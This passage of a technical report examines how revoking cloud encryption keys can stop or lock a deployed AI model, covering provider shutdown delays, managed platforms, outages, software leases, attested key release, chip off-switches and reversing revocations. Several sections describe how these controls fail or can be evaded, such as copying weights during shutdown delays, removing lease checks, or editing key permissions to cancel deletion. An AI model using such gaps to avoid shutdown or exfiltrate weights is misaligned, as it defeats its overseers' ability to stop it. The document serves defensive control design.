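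Removing permissions, Google's fastest revocation method, may not trigger the shutdown. Google counts it as revocation elsewhere, but its instructions for the shutdown option mention only disabling or deleting the key. An operator who removes permissions because it is a few seconds faster should also disable the key.

Both features respond to the keys of attached disks, so they may not work in the example deployment. If a server runs the model from local drives and its operating system disk is encrypted under the provider's own key, revoking the company's root key would not cause Azure or Google to shut it down. The company can fix this by encrypting every server's operating system disk under the same root key as the checkpoint. Attaching even a small, empty disk encrypted under that key should be enough to make a server shut down when the key is revoked.

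In AWS's disk example, nothing shuts down automatically. A company on AWS would have to stop its servers itself or write a program that stops them whenever someone disables the root key.

The weights can be copied many times before these waiting periods end. At 160 seconds per copy, one server could send the complete checkpoint to 22 machines, one after another, during Azure's one-hour wait, and to 157 during Google's 7-hour wait. Automatic shutdown is therefore useful against a model that is misbehaving on its current servers, but it would come too late to stop someone who is copying the weights unless the company had also restricted the servers' network connections.

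### What managed AI platforms document

Many companies upload a model to a managed AI platform, or train a customised version of the provider's model there, instead of running their own GPU servers. These customers can delete their deployments but cannot shut down the servers, so whether revoking a key affects a running model depends on how the provider responds. Google and OpenAI both document that revocation affects running models, but only OpenAI says how long this takes.

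Google Cloud's customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) cover the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, previously called Vertex AI. The customer's key encrypts the model files behind each endpoint, the address where a deployed model receives requests, but not data in memory. If the customer disables the key, Google automatically removes the model from service, which encryption alone would not do. Disabling the key also pauses the job that monitors the deployed model for anomalies. Google doesn't specify which happens first, so the model might run unmonitored, even if only briefly, which would be a poor result in an emergency. The key does not apply to tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

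OpenAI lets business customers protect their stored data with a root key in their own cloud account. OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* tells customers who revoke that key to wait one hour for all of OpenAI's cached entries to expire. After that, API customers can no longer use their earlier fine-tuned models, which are versions of OpenAI's models that they have trained further. A test request might still succeed during the first hour, but customers can check immediately whether OpenAI has processed the revocation.

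By contrast, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, which appears to date from about 2024, revoking the customer's key prevents new fine-tuning and new deployments of fine-tuned models. Models that the customer had already deployed "continue to operate and serve traffic" until someone deletes those deployments.

Disabling customer-managed keys in the same AI service's settings leaves the customer's key enabled and switches the service to keys that Microsoft manages. The data stays readable, and the customer can no longer lock it by revoking their own key. To lock the data, the customer has to disable the key in the key vault, where Azure stores it.

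Microsoft warns that in Foundry, its current platform, data encrypted under a revoked key is inaccessible until the customer restores the key. It lists project files, uploads and evaluation data among the things the key protects. It does not say what happens to a model already in service, so Foundry may still have the earlier behaviour.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for ready-made and customised models, is also unclear on this point. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* states that Bedrock cannot access an imported model after the customer withdraws its permission to use the key. It does not say how soon this takes effect or what happens to copies that Bedrock has already loaded. For on-demand use, Bedrock creates temporary permissions to decrypt a model, which end when the operation is complete. For customised models with reserved capacity, AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes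 similar permissions for when the customer sets up that capacity. This suggests that Bedrock needs the key to load a model but not to answer each request, in which case a model on reserved capacity could keep running long after revocation. Confirming this would require a test or a written answer from AWS.

SageMaker, another AWS platform, gives customers more control over the machines that train and serve their models. AWS's *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints* advises customers to put sensitive data on the platform's storage volumes or in S3, because they can protect both with their own keys. If those volumes behave like the disk in AWS's Nitro example, a SageMaker endpoint would keep serving its model after a revocation, but the advice covers only storage and does not confirm this.

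On any of these platforms, the safest course is to revoke the key and then delete the deployment. A customer could also rehearse the procedure with a small, harmless model and measure how long its endpoint keeps responding after revocation.

### Outages as unplanned tests

When a key service fails, customers lose access to their keys, as they would after a revocation. Incident reports can therefore show how other systems respond to losing key access, although none of the three below involves AI models.

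On 29 January 2019, a failure in the internet's address system made Azure's key vaults unreachable for some databases whose customers supplied their own encryption keys. The failure began at 10:45 UTC, and The Register (2019) traced it to the network company CenturyLink. Microsoft had built an automated process to respond when a customer removed such a key. That process ran during the outage and deleted the databases from the service. Microsoft restored them from copies that were five minutes old, so customers lost the last five minutes of data.

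According to Microsoft's own analysis, reproduced in BornCity's *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups*, the damage was limited to a small subset of customers and all the databases came back. Microsoft also reported that the fault hampered the response, as some alerts did not fire for a time and customers may have been unable to log in to the Azure management portal. A company that relied on an automatic lock could likewise have its model shut down by a network fault while its engineers were unable to see why.

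The incident shows that an automated system can treat an unreachable key as one its owner has withdrawn. An AI deployment's automatic response to a missing key should therefore be to stop the model, which is easy to undo, and never to delete anything. Neither Microsoft nor Google explains why it can take an hour or more to shut down virtual machines, but a plausible reason is to tolerate short outages.

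An AWS incident on 19 April 2022 is closer to the situation of a running model. For about two hours, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region had trouble launching new virtual machines with encrypted disks. AWS said in every status update, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2022), that existing machines were unaffected. We would expect this pattern from the Nitro example, because only new launches have to unwrap a data key. But AWS did not identify the key service as the cause in these updates, so the incident fits that expectation without proving it.

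Google's key service partially failed on 31 March 2022. According to Google Cloud's *us multiregion* (2022), requests produced errors for 2 hours and 58 minutes after a batch job began reading a huge number of objects from Google's storage service. The storage service depends on the key service, and the extra load overwhelmed part of the key service. Customers noticed errors mainly in one project. A surge of reads can therefore cause a key service failure, which can in turn prevent stored files from being read. A hundred servers reloading a model would create a much smaller surge if the checkpoint consisted of 1,000 files, but a company that had split its checkpoint into millions of pieces could cause a similar failure.

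### A timeline for the example deployment

The table shows what would happen on each of the three large clouds if the company's security officer disabled the root key, removed the servers' permission to use it, and did nothing else. In this scenario, the same root key also protects every server's operating system disk, the company's own software caches data keys for at most one hour, and the company has chosen Google's shutdown option if it uses Google's cloud.

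| Minutes after the order | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officer gives both orders. All 100 servers continue to run the model. | Assumed |
| Less than 1 | On AWS, the key service usually stops unwrapping data keys within a few seconds. On Google's cloud, the removed permissions stop working. | Documented by AWS and Google Cloud |
| 1 | On Google's cloud, the disabled key has normally stopped working for everyone, including programs that the officer overlooked. | Documented by Google Cloud |
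| 3 | A server under hostile control could have sent one complete copy of the weights to another machine. | Calculated for a 100-gigabit connection |
| Several | On AWS, the key service has stopped unwrapping data keys even in slow cases. | Documented by AWS, without an exact figure |
| 60 | The company's own cached data keys expire. | Assumed |
| About 60 | On Azure, disk reads and writes start to fail. The virtual machines shut down automatically, at a time that Microsoft does not specify. | Documented by Microsoft |
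| 420 | On Google's cloud, the virtual machines have shut down. | Documented by Google Cloud |
| No limit | On AWS, the servers keep running the model and reading their attached disks. | Documented for disks by AWS, inferred for the model |

In Google's exceptional cases, the disabled key could work for several hours longer for any program that still had permission.

The company could take the model out of service sooner by ordering the provider to stop the servers right after revoking the key. Assuming each server takes 5 minutes to stop and the provider stops all 100 at once, the model would be out of service by about minute 6 on any of the three clouds. The company could replace the 5-minute assumption with its own figure from a drill. Revoking the key first matters because large deployments usually have a program that automatically replaces failed servers. If the officer stopped the servers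 first, that program could start new ones, unwrap the data keys and load the model again before anyone had disabled the root key.

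## Can a running model be made to depend on its key?

Disabling the root key does not stop a loaded model, because the GPUs already have the unencrypted weights. In principle, they could work with encrypted weights instead. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so someone would need a key to read every answer the model gave. But it is far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes per pass, which produces roughly one word. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the company's one-trillion-weight model would take weeks per word.

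Practical designs therefore leave the weights unencrypted while the model runs. In the simplest design, the software discards the weights unless it keeps receiving permission.

### Leases

A lease is permission that runs out. The serving program, which loads the weights and answers requests, has to renew its lease regularly or shut itself down. The company could build this on an ordinary key service:

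1. Once a minute, the program sends the key service a small test value wrapped under the root key and asks the service to unwrap it.
2. If the right value comes back, the program extends its lease to a fixed time after it sent the request.
3. If the lease expires, the program stops answering, overwrites the weights in GPU memory and exits.
4. To start again, the program has to load the encrypted checkpoint, which requires the root key as usual.

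Nothing is permanently lost in step 3, because the encrypted files are still in storage. But step 4 works only if the copies on the servers' local drives are also encrypted, as they are at the stricter company described earlier.

Let L be the length of the lease, r the time between renewals, and d the delay between a revocation order and the point when the key service starts refusing renewals, which is usually under a minute. The last successful renewal comes at most d after the order, so the model stops no later than d + L after the order. A complete outage of the key service also prevents renewals. Each server has between L − r and L left on its lease when an outage begins, so an outage shorter than L − r stops no servers.

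The table shows the results for renewals every minute. The last column assumes a complete outage of 2 hours and 58 minutes, the length of a partial outage of Google's key service in March 2022.

| Lease | Longest a model can run after the key service starts to refuse | Outages that stop no server | Longest a server is stopped by the 178-minute outage, before reloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Under 4 minutes | 174 minutes |
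| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Under 14 minutes | 164 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | Under 59 minutes | 119 minutes |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | Under 179 minutes | Not stopped |

The company can improve on this trade-off by treating a refusal differently from an outage. A working key service explicitly refuses to use a disabled key, whereas a failed one returns some other error or nothing at all. The program could stop at the first refusal but keep running until its lease expires if it gets no clear answer. With a 3-hour lease and renewals every minute, an ordinary revocation would then stop the model within about 2 minutes, and the model would keep running through an outage of almost 3 hours.

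However, anyone who controls the server's network connection can block the refusal, so the 3-hour limit is the one that matters against an attacker. A company that revokes access by switching off its external key proxy also loses the advantage, because its servers can't distinguish the shutdown from an outage.

Frequent retries help with partial failures. A program that tries every 10 seconds gets 30 attempts during a 5-minute lease. If half of all requests failed at random, the chance of all 30 failing would be about one in a billion, although errors in real failures tend to cluster. At that rate, the company's 100 servers would send a total of 10 requests a second, far below the capacity that AWS recommends for an external key manager.

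The program could also stop answering when a 5-minute lease expires but keep the weights in memory for another hour, so that it could resume within seconds after a short outage. That would be enough to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but not to stop someone from copying the weights from memory.

OpenAI's cached entries already expire after one hour, which works much like a one-hour lease on its customers' fine-tuned models. But anyone who controls the server can get around a software lease by deleting the expiry check, turning back the clock or copying the weights. To enforce the lease, the company must give the key only to a program that contains the check, and prevent anyone from altering that program while it runs.

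### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing can do both. The program runs in a hardware-protected area that even the server's operating system cannot read, and the hardware provides attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way. With a GPU that supports confidential computing, the process is roughly as follows:

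1. The company builds the serving program and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. It sets the key service to release the data key only to software with this fingerprint.
2. A server starts the program in the protected area. The hardware takes fingerprints of the program, the operating system and the startup process.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it.
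4. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
5. The GPU provides signed evidence about itself, so the program can check it before sending any weights. The two then set up an encrypted connection.
6. The program sends its signed document and the wrapped data key to the key service.
7. The key service checks the signature and fingerprints, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
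8. The program decrypts the weights in the protected area and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own memory.

The key service decrypts the wrapped data key with the root key, encrypts the resulting data key with the program's public key, and returns it. The program then decrypts the data key with its private key. The server's operating system relays the encrypted data key but cannot decrypt it without the program's private key.

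In another version, the GPU obtains the data key itself and the server only passes along encrypted files. A GPU without these features can still be attached to a protected area on the main processor. But the weights then travel to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

Large models complicate all of these versions. The company's 2 TB of weights would fill at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and these GPUs must constantly exchange data to run one copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these connections outside the scope of their design. The connections may also account for much of the slowdown, because data passes between the GPUs for every word, while the weights travel from the main processor to the GPUs only once, when the model loads.

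### What attestation adds

Attestation addresses the weak point of ordinary envelope encryption, the moment when the plain data key is exposed on a server. With attestation, the key goes only to approved software, so the company can choose a program that never saves the key or sends it out. This also helps an outside party that holds the root key, because without attestation that party can't tell whether the company has been saving data keys.

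Even with attestation, once the program has the data key, the model keeps running after revocation, as it would on an ordinary server. The cloud provider can still shut the server down, because confidential computing protects the contents of the machine but does not guarantee that the machine stays on.

Attestation makes a lease much harder to evade. If the approved program contains the lease check, nobody can remove the check without changing the program's fingerprint, and the key service will not give the data key to the altered version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's procedure ends when the key is delivered, so the lease would have to be added. It could expire after a set time, which would require a clock that the server's owner can't turn back, or after the program has produced a set number of words, which it can count without a clock.

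The approach works only if the approved program is sound. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to inspect its source code, build it independently and compare the results, since a compromised build machine could insert a leak. A company relying on a lease would need the same inspection to confirm that the lease check works. When someone finds a flaw in an approved version, the company must also remove that version's fingerprint from the key service's rules. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, obtain the key legitimately and exploit the flaw. Hardware flaws could also defeat the protection.

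### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, and some providers' services can already check attestation. But an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account can edit the rules to give themselves permission to decrypt. Running a key service on the company's own machine avoids that risk, but the company then has to protect the keys and check the attestation documents itself, and both are hard to get right.

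The third option is to run the key service in the protected area alongside the model, so that the root key never leaves that area. This protects best against theft, but the company could no longer disable the key from a cloud console. It would have to build and test in advance a way for the program in the protected area to accept a revocation order.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. The weights would then be locked unless someone acted to unlock them. Leases couldn't be renewed through the same service, because renewal requires it to be reachable all the time. The company could instead renew leases through a separate service that can't unwrap data keys.

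### RAND's recommendations and current use

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends confidential computing as part of protecting the most dangerous models. Of its five security levels, level 4 is meant to withstand state-backed attackers, and level 5 even the most capable nations. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires at both levels that the encryption key be generated and stored inside the protected area, that this area resist physical attack, and that the program be specified in advance, audited and signed. They conclude that these requirements effectively mean putting the key service in the third location.

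At level 5, RAND adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to retrieve the key. That would make revocation more reliable, because nobody could get around it with a spare key, but a fault that destroyed the key would also lock out the company. RAND also recommends developing devices like HSMs that are specialised for machine learning, which might run a model without releasing its weights.

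The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024, and considered level 5 as a whole unachievable at the time. All of this advice is about theft, and the requirements Pattern Labs and Anthropic list for levels 4 and 5 do not include stopping a running model.

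Parts of the technology are now in commercial use. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer protected areas on their main processors, and Nvidia's H100 GPU supports confidential computing directly. Cohere's *Security Model* documents a service that protects customers' prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure. A service can protect this data without protecting the model's weights, or vice versa. Anthropic gives the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for adopting confidential inference, but said it was still "researching and building" the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027 at about 70%.

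### Encrypted model formats

Attested release needs encrypted files that standard AI software can load. Zhu and colleagues built a format for this, CryptoTensors, by extending Safetensors, a widely used format for model weights. CryptoTensors applies envelope encryption separately to each tensor (a block of weights), with a master key as the root key. The file's header stays readable so that software can still find individual tensors, and a digital signature protects it from tampering. The header also contains the conditions for releasing the master key, which may include attestation.

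To load a file, the software checks the signature and sends the header to a key broker, a server that decides whether the conditions are met. If they are, the broker sends back the master key. This is weaker than a cloud key service, which never releases the root key. A machine that kept the master key could decrypt every tensor wrapped under it, even after the broker revoked its access.

The format also doesn't make a running model depend on its key. The software decrypts each tensor when it first needs it and keeps the decrypted copy in memory. Unused tensors stay encrypted, but a conventional model uses all its weights for every word, so this offers no protection after the first answer.

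Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. With Hugging Face Transformers, a common library for running models, encryption increased the largest model's loading time from 21 to 108 seconds. The slowdown was greater with vLLM, a library built for serving many users, which took 112 seconds to load the same model instead of 8. They report an average slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but their measurements give 6 to 20 times, depending on the model. After loading, the models ran nearly as fast as they did without encryption.

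Most of the delay came from steps other than decryption. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds, and decryption took only 0.06 of those. The software spent most of the remaining time copying data from one part of memory to another, which better engineering could reduce. At the speed of the largest Transformers test, loading the company's 2 TB checkpoint would take about 55 minutes. With leases, each server stopped by an outage would need that long to recover.

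CryptoTensors is a proof of concept, but some products already support encrypted loading, including Microsoft's Windows ML and Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave.

### Locking a model with a few of its own weights

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts could give strong confidentiality with little overhead. Other researchers have tried to disable a model by altering or removing a small share of its weights. They call the missing values a key, although it is not a cryptographic key. Someone who steals the locked model can still read most of its weights, so the lock works only if they can't easily repair the model.

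Further training can defeat some of these locks, so an owner could remove one by accident during a routine update. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier schemes by locking an image classifier, fine-tuning it for a new task and measuring its accuracy without the key. On a set of pictures in ten categories, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the classifier reached up to 93.4% accuracy without the key, compared with 94.3% for authorised users.

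The AdaLoc scheme removes the 5% of the network's neurons with the largest weights and confines all later updates to those neurons. Without them, the updated classifier did no better than guessing. In a separate test, an attacker fine-tuned the locked model with up to 20% of the training data. The attacker's best result was 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories, compared with 92.6% for authorised users.

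That is weak evidence that AdaLoc would resist a capable thief. Twenty percent of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 pictures, and a simple classifier trained from scratch on those would normally score far above 28%. The attacker would have done better by ignoring the stolen model, which suggests that the attack was poor. Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who use knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses the weights to remove. They also tested only classifiers, and acknowledge that text-generating models may behave differently.

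A related scheme, TaylorMLP, publishes transformed weights that run more slowly than the originals and are supposed to conceal them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered the original weights in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. They argue that such schemes rely on informal claims that the weights are hard to recover, without a proof that links this difficulty to well-studied mathematical problems. For stored weights, ordinary encryption of the whole file is safer.

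Erasing a few weights could still disable a running model, without clearing all of its memory, if those weights stayed in a protected area that took part in every calculation. AdaLoc is designed for this arrangement, but 5% of the company's checkpoint is about 100 gigabytes. According to Wang and colleagues, the processors they consider typically have around 10 megabytes of secure memory, which is 10,000 times too little.

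### Chips that need a licence

A lease can also be part of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to each AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has an allowance:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block's allowance is zero.
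2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

The chip stops unless someone authorises it to continue, because a signal to switch off might never reach a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. To bypass this, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks that check the authorisation's signature without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain only the public key, so there is no secret to extract from them.

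Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Unlike key revocation, this method could stop a model whose weights someone had already decrypted, if it was running on these chips. But it would also stop everything else running on them. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models. Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing keys could unlock the chips indefinitely, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would become permanently unusable.

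The lease would be much longer than a software lease. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that the authoriser has time to restore contact after a network failure. A model could therefore run for days after the authoriser stopped issuing licences. An idle chip would keep its allowance as long as it had power, because the blocks count operations rather than hours.

The design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. One copy of the example model could fit on 25 H100-sized chips, so an attacker who unlocked only a few dozen, even slowly and at great expense, might still be able to run it.

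Petrie's paper describes a design and does not report a working chip. New hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and older chips without security blocks would remain in use even longer.

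## Can a revocation be reversed, and by whom?

The company can reverse a revocation as long as a copy of the root key survives, usually with one or two commands. So can anyone else whose account has the right permissions, because the key service does not check who ordered the revocation or why. But some of what stopped while the key was unavailable may not restart when the key is restored, and an order to delete the key can be cancelled only before a deadline.

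### How to undo each step

| What the company did | How to undo it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the root key | Enable it | Anyone with permission to enable keys |
| Removed a server's permission to use the key | Grant the permission again | Anyone who can edit the key's permissions |
| Disconnected an AWS external key store | Reconnect it | Anyone with sufficient rights in the company's AWS account |
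| Switched off the external key proxy | Switch it on again | Whoever runs the proxy |
| Removed the provider's copy of an imported key | Import the same key again | Someone with both the original key and permission to import it |
| Scheduled the key for deletion | Cancel the deletion, then enable the key if it comes back disabled | Anyone with the permissions to do so before the waiting period ends |

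A company that both disabled the key and removed permissions has to undo both to restore access. AWS treats enabling a key and cancelling its deletion as separate operations. A key can't be enabled while its deletion is pending, so an employee who can only enable keys can't stop the deletion. But AWS still accepts changes to the key's permissions during that time, so anyone who can edit them could give themselves the right to cancel. A company that wants a deletion to go through therefore has to restrict both who can cancel it and who can edit the key's permissions.

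Restoring access to a key can undo a mistaken revocation. In a support case that Microsoft describes, a customer switched a database from a key the customer managed to one managed by Microsoft. Sixteen days later, the customer removed access to the old key, and the database became unavailable within minutes. Restoring access fixed the problem, but this would not have been possible if the customer had permanently destroyed the key.

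### What does not come back by itself

Google Cloud lets customers choose whether revoking a key shuts down a virtual machine, but it has no option to restart the machine automatically when the key is restored. The company in the example should expect its 100 servers to stay off until someone starts them. Each server would then have to load the checkpoint again.

Microsoft warns that deleting an Azure key vault also deletes the role assignments that grant access to it, and that recovering the vault doesn't restore them. The keys would be back, but servers that relied on those assignments couldn't use them until an administrator recreated the assignments.

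According to Microsoft's *Azure SQL transparent data encryption with customer-managed key*, an Azure SQL database that loses access to its key recovers automatically within an hour if the customer restores access within 30 minutes. After that, an administrator has to bring it back through Azure's web portal, which Microsoft estimated in 2022 would take between a few minutes and several hours, depending on the size of the database. The database also loses many of its settings, including its policy for keeping long-term backups. Microsoft therefore advises customers to set up an alert that goes off within 30 minutes of a database losing its key.

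A company that serves an AI model could reduce this risk by recording its servers' settings and checking them against that record before putting the model back into service. The network restrictions and monitoring matter most, because a model restored without them could be more dangerous than it was before the revocation.

### The Azure SQL deletions of January 2019

A revocation is much harder to reverse if an automated system has already deleted the data. During the Azure outage of 29 January 2019, an automated process deleted databases whose keys it could not reach.

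Microsoft, in an analysis reproduced by BornCity, traced the outage to a software update at an outside company that provided address lookups for Azure. The update exposed a data corruption problem on that company's primary servers and affected its secondary servers.

Microsoft had a documented rule for deleting databases that lost access to their keys. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) quotes the company's guide at the time, in which Microsoft warned that databases would be dropped "within 24 hours" if a firewall cut them off from the key vault. According to Microsoft, the main outage lasted from 21:00 to 23:05 UTC. If the automated process had waited the full 24 hours, the connection would have returned long before any database was deleted.

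The Register put the start of the outage at 10:45 UTC, but Microsoft's time is more likely to be right. *All Deployments* (2019), an incident log from the login-security company Duo, shows that Duo was investigating failed connections to Microsoft at 21:41 UTC and that all connections were succeeding again by 21:49. The log also quotes Microsoft's status page, which named Level 3 as the address provider. CenturyLink, the company The Register blamed, had bought Level 3 in 2017, so both accounts identify the same source.

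Microsoft restored all the databases but did not say how many it had deleted. It asked customers to work out whether the few minutes of lost transactions mattered to their business. The restored copies had new names, so customers also had to rename them before resuming normal use. Microsoft waived two months of charges for the restored databases and three months for the originals.

The recovery worked because Microsoft had separate copies of the data and the customers' keys still existed. A finished checkpoint would be easier to restore than a busy database because it doesn't change, so an older copy is just as good. But if the deleted checkpoint was the only copy, recovering the key would not restore it.

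When Azure SQL loses a key, it now makes the database inaccessible instead of dropping it. It also distinguishes a refusal from a network fault, as a well-designed lease would. If the key vault returns an error such as a refusal, the database becomes inaccessible after 30 minutes. After a network fault, the service waits 24 hours before trying to make the database inaccessible, and the database comes back online automatically when the fault is over. But if the database has to move to a standby server during those 24 hours, it becomes unavailable because the move erases the cached key.

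### How long the waiting periods last

A key pending deletion is already unusable, so the waiting period delays only the permanent loss of access to the files. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft set different limits on the length of this period, according to their documentation.

| Service | Shortest wait | Default | Longest wait | When the company chooses the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | With each deletion order |
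| Google Cloud | 24 hours, or none for import-only keys | 30 days | 120 days | When it creates the key |
| Azure with purge protection | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | When it creates the key vault |
| Azure without purge protection | None, if someone purges the key | 90 days | 90 days | When it creates the key vault |

AWS may take up to 24 hours longer to delete a key than the customer asked for. If the company orders a deletion at noon on 1 March with a 7-day wait, it should assume that someone could still recover the key until noon on 9 March. The AWS console shows the scheduled date and time of deletion.

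The last column of the table matters most in an emergency. On AWS, the security officer can choose the 7-day minimum waiting period after learning that a model is dangerous. On Google's cloud and Azure, someone set the waiting period when they created the key or the vault, perhaps before the model existed, and nobody can change it afterwards. A developer using either of those services has to decide in advance which checkpoints it might want to destroy quickly.

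Google also lets an organisation set a minimum wait before destruction for all its new keys, from 7 to 120 days. According to Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction*, this can't guarantee a short wait, so a security team that wants fast destruction has to check the setting on each new key.

### Purge protection on Azure

Deleting a key in Azure normally makes it unusable but recoverable during a waiting period. Azure destroys the key when that period ends, or immediately if someone gives a second order to purge it.

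Purge protection stops anyone from purging a deleted key early. Microsoft compares it to "a recycle bin with a time-based lock" and says nobody, including Microsoft, can override it or switch it off. Without purge protection, a single employee may be able to both delete and purge a key. In Azure's Managed HSM, for example, the Crypto Officer role can recover or purge a deleted key.

Purge protection is off by default, but most Azure services that use customers' keys, including Storage, require it. Microsoft began requiring it for Azure SQL in April 2022, explaining that an attacker could otherwise delete and purge keys to cut customers off from their databases.

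A company that keeps its checkpoint in Azure Storage under its own root key therefore cannot destroy that key in less than 7 days. If it accepted the default when it created the vault, it has to wait 90 days. To destroy the weights faster, the company could encrypt them with a separate key before uploading and destroy that key itself.

### Imported keys

When a company deletes AWS's copy of a key it imported, AWS keeps its record of the key and marks it as pending import. Someone with permission and the original key material can make the key usable again by importing that material, even a year later.

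After a key is fully deleted, a customer who still has the original key can use it to restore access on Google Cloud but not on AWS. AWS ties every wrapped data key to the particular key record that wrapped it. Once AWS has deleted that record, importing the original key under a new one does not help, and AWS considers the data unrecoverable. Google Cloud treats destruction as permanent unless the customer re-imports the original key to restore the destroyed version. To make the weights permanently unreadable on Google Cloud, the company therefore also has to destroy its own copy of the key. Google can allow a waiting period of zero for import-only keys presumably because it expects the customer to have the original.

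On AWS, the company can combine both kinds of deletion:

1. It removes the imported key material, which locks the files.
2. It schedules the key's record for deletion with a 7-day wait.
3. During those 7 days, AWS refuses to import anything into that record. To restore the key, someone would have to cancel the deletion and then import the original.
4. After the wait, AWS deletes the record, and even the original can't restore it.

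An intruder who controlled the company's AWS account but did not have the original key material could not reverse the revocation at any stage. The company has both, so it could correct a mistake for a week. If it were certain about the revocation, it could destroy the original at the start so that nobody could import it, but then it could not correct a mistake.

Azure customers can back up a key to a file that only an Azure key vault can load. Microsoft recommends this to Azure SQL customers as protection against losing the key. But it warns that disabling or deleting a key has no effect on copies already restored to another vault. A company that relies on revocation therefore has to know who has the backup files and which vaults hold restored copies.

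### External keys

AWS's waiting period, which protects ordinary keys against mistaken deletion, does not cover a key held in an external key store on the customer's own equipment. If an administrator deletes the key there, AWS has no copy of it and no pending deletion to cancel. The loss may be immediate and final, depending on whether the external key manager has its own waiting period and whether anyone made a backup.

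AWS would also still list its half of the key as enabled, because it does not update the status when someone disables or deletes the external key. Every request to use the key would fail. An engineer who looked only at the AWS console might think the problem could be fixed there, even though the missing key was held outside AWS.

AWS deletes its half only after a waiting period, but once it has, the surviving external key can't unlock the files. With a manually managed external key at Google, destroying the version in Google's service doesn't affect the external key. With a coordinated one, Google destroys its own version first, then sends the customer's key manager a request to destroy the external key. A single order in Google's console could therefore destroy both, although the customer could cancel it at any time during the waiting period.

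### A recovery key held by the provider

Some providers keep a spare key in case the customer loses its own. Microsoft does this for organisations that use the Customer Key feature of Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software, to protect their data with their own root keys. Microsoft generates the spare and stores it where customers have no direct access to it, according to its *Learn about the availability key for Customer Key*.

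Microsoft stores three copies of the key that protects an organisation's data keys. Each copy is encrypted with a different root key: two belong to the customer, and the third is called the availability key. Any one of these root keys is enough to recover the protected key. If the customer loses both of its own root keys, it can create two new ones and ask Microsoft to use the availability key to move the data over to them. The re-encryption takes up to 72 hours.

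When a user tries to open a mailbox, the service first tries R1 and R2. If both fail because of a technical fault, it uses the availability key instead. If the customer has revoked the keys, by deleting them or removing permission to use them, the user's request fails. But Microsoft's internal processes, such as virus scans, indexing and searches for legal evidence, can still use the availability key to read the data.

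To end that access, the customer has to get the availability key destroyed. Microsoft requires the following steps for mailboxes:

1. The customer removes the email service's permission to use both of its root keys.
2. It submits a permanent purge request and asks Microsoft for a legal document.
3. An executive or another authorised representative signs the document.
4. Microsoft verifies the signature, marks the mailboxes for permanent deletion and removes the availability key.

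This makes a mistaken or malicious purge unlikely, but it is far too slow for an emergency. Microsoft offers it only to organisations that are leaving the service completely, and even then not for files in SharePoint and OneDrive or for encryption policies that cover several services at once.

A developer could protect a checkpoint in the same way, by wrapping its data keys under a second root key and storing that key somewhere safe. How well revocation worked would depend on the rules for using the spare key. Microsoft's email service uses the availability key automatically, whereas SharePoint and OneDrive use it only when someone explicitly requests a recovery. Requiring an explicit request is much better for model weights, because automatic recovery might let a process keep loading a model that the company had tried to lock. Companies that use a managed AI platform should ask whether the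 provider has a recovery key and what triggers its use.

### Protection against sabotage, and time to undo the order

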